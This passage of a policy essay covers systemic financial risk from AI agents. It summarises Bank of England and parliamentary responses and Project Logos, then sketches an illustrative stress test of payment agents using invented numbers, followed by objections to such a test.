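In its 2025 paper, the Bank of England identified four dangers. Many lenders could misjudge the same risk because their models share a flaw. Trading systems could all react to a shock in the same way. Firms could depend on a few AI suppliers. Attackers could use AI against the financial system. The first three are shared causes of failure, which is consistent with the experimental evidence on agents.

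The Bank watched for these dangers mainly through its AI survey, conversations with firms and ordinary market data. It listed AI incident reports and system-wide exercises as tools it might add later. It also warned that AI is hard to monitor because firms use it in many internal processes, where its effects may not show up in market prices or measures of a firm's strength.

Parliament's Treasury Committee thought this was too slow. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), in January 2026 it accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach and called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. Neither ran such tests for markets or cyberattacks at the time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee also wanted the Treasury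 to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the description but agreed that stress tests were valuable. The Bank was studying how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and working on simulations of AI agents that trade. Only the simulations deal directly with how agents affect one another, and Breeden did not promise a separate AI stress test. Breeden also said financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, though this could change quickly.

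The simulations became Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In the project, AI agents act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. BIS's *Project Logos*, a summary of the plan, says the researchers will compare the agents with simpler programs that follow fixed rules, look for what makes the agents act alike, and test whether interventions help. Breeden hopes to learn, for example, whether agents would herd less if their goals took account of public policy.

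Project Logos should show what agents can do under controlled conditions. But its designers choose the agents' instructions, just as the designers of contagion models choose the rules that banks follow. Real firms' agents have private instructions, spending limits and human supervisors, so they could behave differently from the project's agents even if they run on the same models.

Members of the AI Consortium preferred wargames, in which people play through a simulated crisis, to forecasts of specific outcomes. By November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee was asking what happens when many agents react to the same information. It thought they could move deposits and investments so fast that firms and regulators would have little time to respond, even if every agent did what its user wanted. The Bank of England also wrote in its November *Financial Stability Report* that recent incidents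 had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them.

### What a first exercise could look like

The following exercise is an illustration with invented numbers, and no authority has announced one like it. It applies the two-round design of the Bank of England's system-wide exercise to agents that make payments for consumers and small businesses.

Payments are a manageable place to start because the money passes through banks and payment companies that the authorities already supervise. The sums would be small at first. In June 2026 Breeden said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, and that people still made the payments. Supervisors could start with trading instead, but trading firms were also using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

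The Bank and the FCA invite the largest banks and payment companies, eight operators of payment agents, and the three companies whose models the agents run on. The regulators can require answers from the firms they supervise, but the model companies take part voluntarily unless the Treasury has designated them.

In this scenario, the agents make 1 million payments a day, of which 40% depend on model A, 35% on model B and 25% on model C. One morning, an update to model A makes agents treat some pending payments as failed and send them again. This kind of fault is plausible. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) list disruption from model updates among the main risks of relying on outside AI suppliers.

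The supervisor would ask operators how soon they would notice a problem, who could stop the agents, and which model they would use instead. It would ask model companies how much extra work they could accept at short notice, and banks when they would block agents from customers' accounts. It would also ask each of them what they expect the others to do.

Suppose the fault affects 5% of payments and the operators need six hours to notice it. Agents on model A make 100,000 payments in that time, so they send 5,000 of them twice. At £60 each, the first-round loss is £300,000, most of which the banks can probably recover.

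The answers about what happens next are more worrying, because the operators would all be relying on the same spare capacity. Each of the eight makes 50,000 payments a day with model A and plans to switch to B or C. The companies that provide B and C could handle 20% more than usual, or 120,000 extra payments a day in total. That is enough for any two operators, but all eight would need to switch at once, leaving 280,000 payments a day with no model to process them. Fund managers in the Bank's exercise similarly relied on repo loans that banks did not plan to make.

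Banks with a quarter of the accounts also say they would block every agent, because they can't tell which model an agent runs on. This would stop 150,000 of the 600,000 daily payments by agents on healthy models. The reaction is realistic, since some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

**Second round.** The authorities tell the participants about both problems and ask what they would change. The banks say that they would block only agents on model A if they could identify them. The operators offer to delay payments that aren't urgent and to ask customers to approve others themselves:

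| | Payments a day |
|---|---|
| Normally made with model A | 400,000 |
| Moved to models B and C | −120,000 |
| Delayed because they are not urgent | −150,000 |
| Approved by customers | −60,000 |
| **Still not made** | **70,000** |

The authorities could also run copies of the operators' real agents in a closed test system and plant the fault, which they cannot do with banks. This would check the operators' answers. In the Bank's 2024 survey, about half of firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, so an honest answer might still be wrong.

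The published report gives the total shortfall, the range of detection times and the share of payments that depends on each model, without naming operators or setting a pass mark. In this example, it would support three measures: gradual updates, reserved capacity at a second model company, and an identifier that shows banks which model an agent uses.

### Objections to such an exercise

Agents can change within weeks, so the results might be out of date before publication. The Bank's first system-wide exercise had this problem even with banks and funds, so an exercise on agents would have to be much faster. Operators could keep the test copies and run them again after each major update, which would cost far less than a new round of questions. Findings about how an agent reacts to a particular fault may be out of date once the next model arrives, but a shortage of spare capacity will probably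 last until somebody pays for more.

A second difficulty is that operators and model companies work across borders. The UK authorities could get part of the data on payments from the UK banks at either end, wherever the operator is based. But the authorities couldn't force a foreign model company to reveal how many customers in other countries would compete for its spare capacity. In the example, the 120,000 might be much too high if businesses in other countries needed to switch on the same day. Breeden has called for central banks to cooperate on technology they all depend on, but authorities seldom share even ordinary stress test results across borders. A national exercise could answer this serious objection only in part.

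Firms will also worry about confidentiality, because agents' records show what people buy and whom they pay, and the agents' instructions may be trade secrets. Supervisors have long experience of keeping banks' secrets, and they could avoid much of the problem by asking for totals instead of individual records. Totals protect firms less well when only three model companies take part, since each could work out a good deal about the other two. A detailed list of weak points would also help attackers, which is a reason to publish some findings only after firms have fixed the weaknesses.

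The hardest objection to answer is that the exercise could give false reassurance. If it found no shortfall, operators might give their agents larger budgets and fewer checks, even though it had tested only one fault in one market. Stress tests gave similar false reassurance about Iceland's banks in 2008. The authorities could reduce this risk by first recreating a real failure, such as the faulty CrowdStrike software update that disrupted businesses around the world in 2024. If the exercise missed the disruption that followed, nobody should trust it when it finds no shortfall. The authorities could also run the test in reverse and report how large a fault would have to be before payments failed, which is harder to mistake for proof of safety.

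Only 2% of surveyed financial firms use agents with broad autonomy, so an early exercise might find little, which is also a reason to wait. But the exercise would take few resources while there are few operators, and it would show the authorities which data they lack before much money is at stake. Bank supervisors usually discovered such gaps only afterwards.
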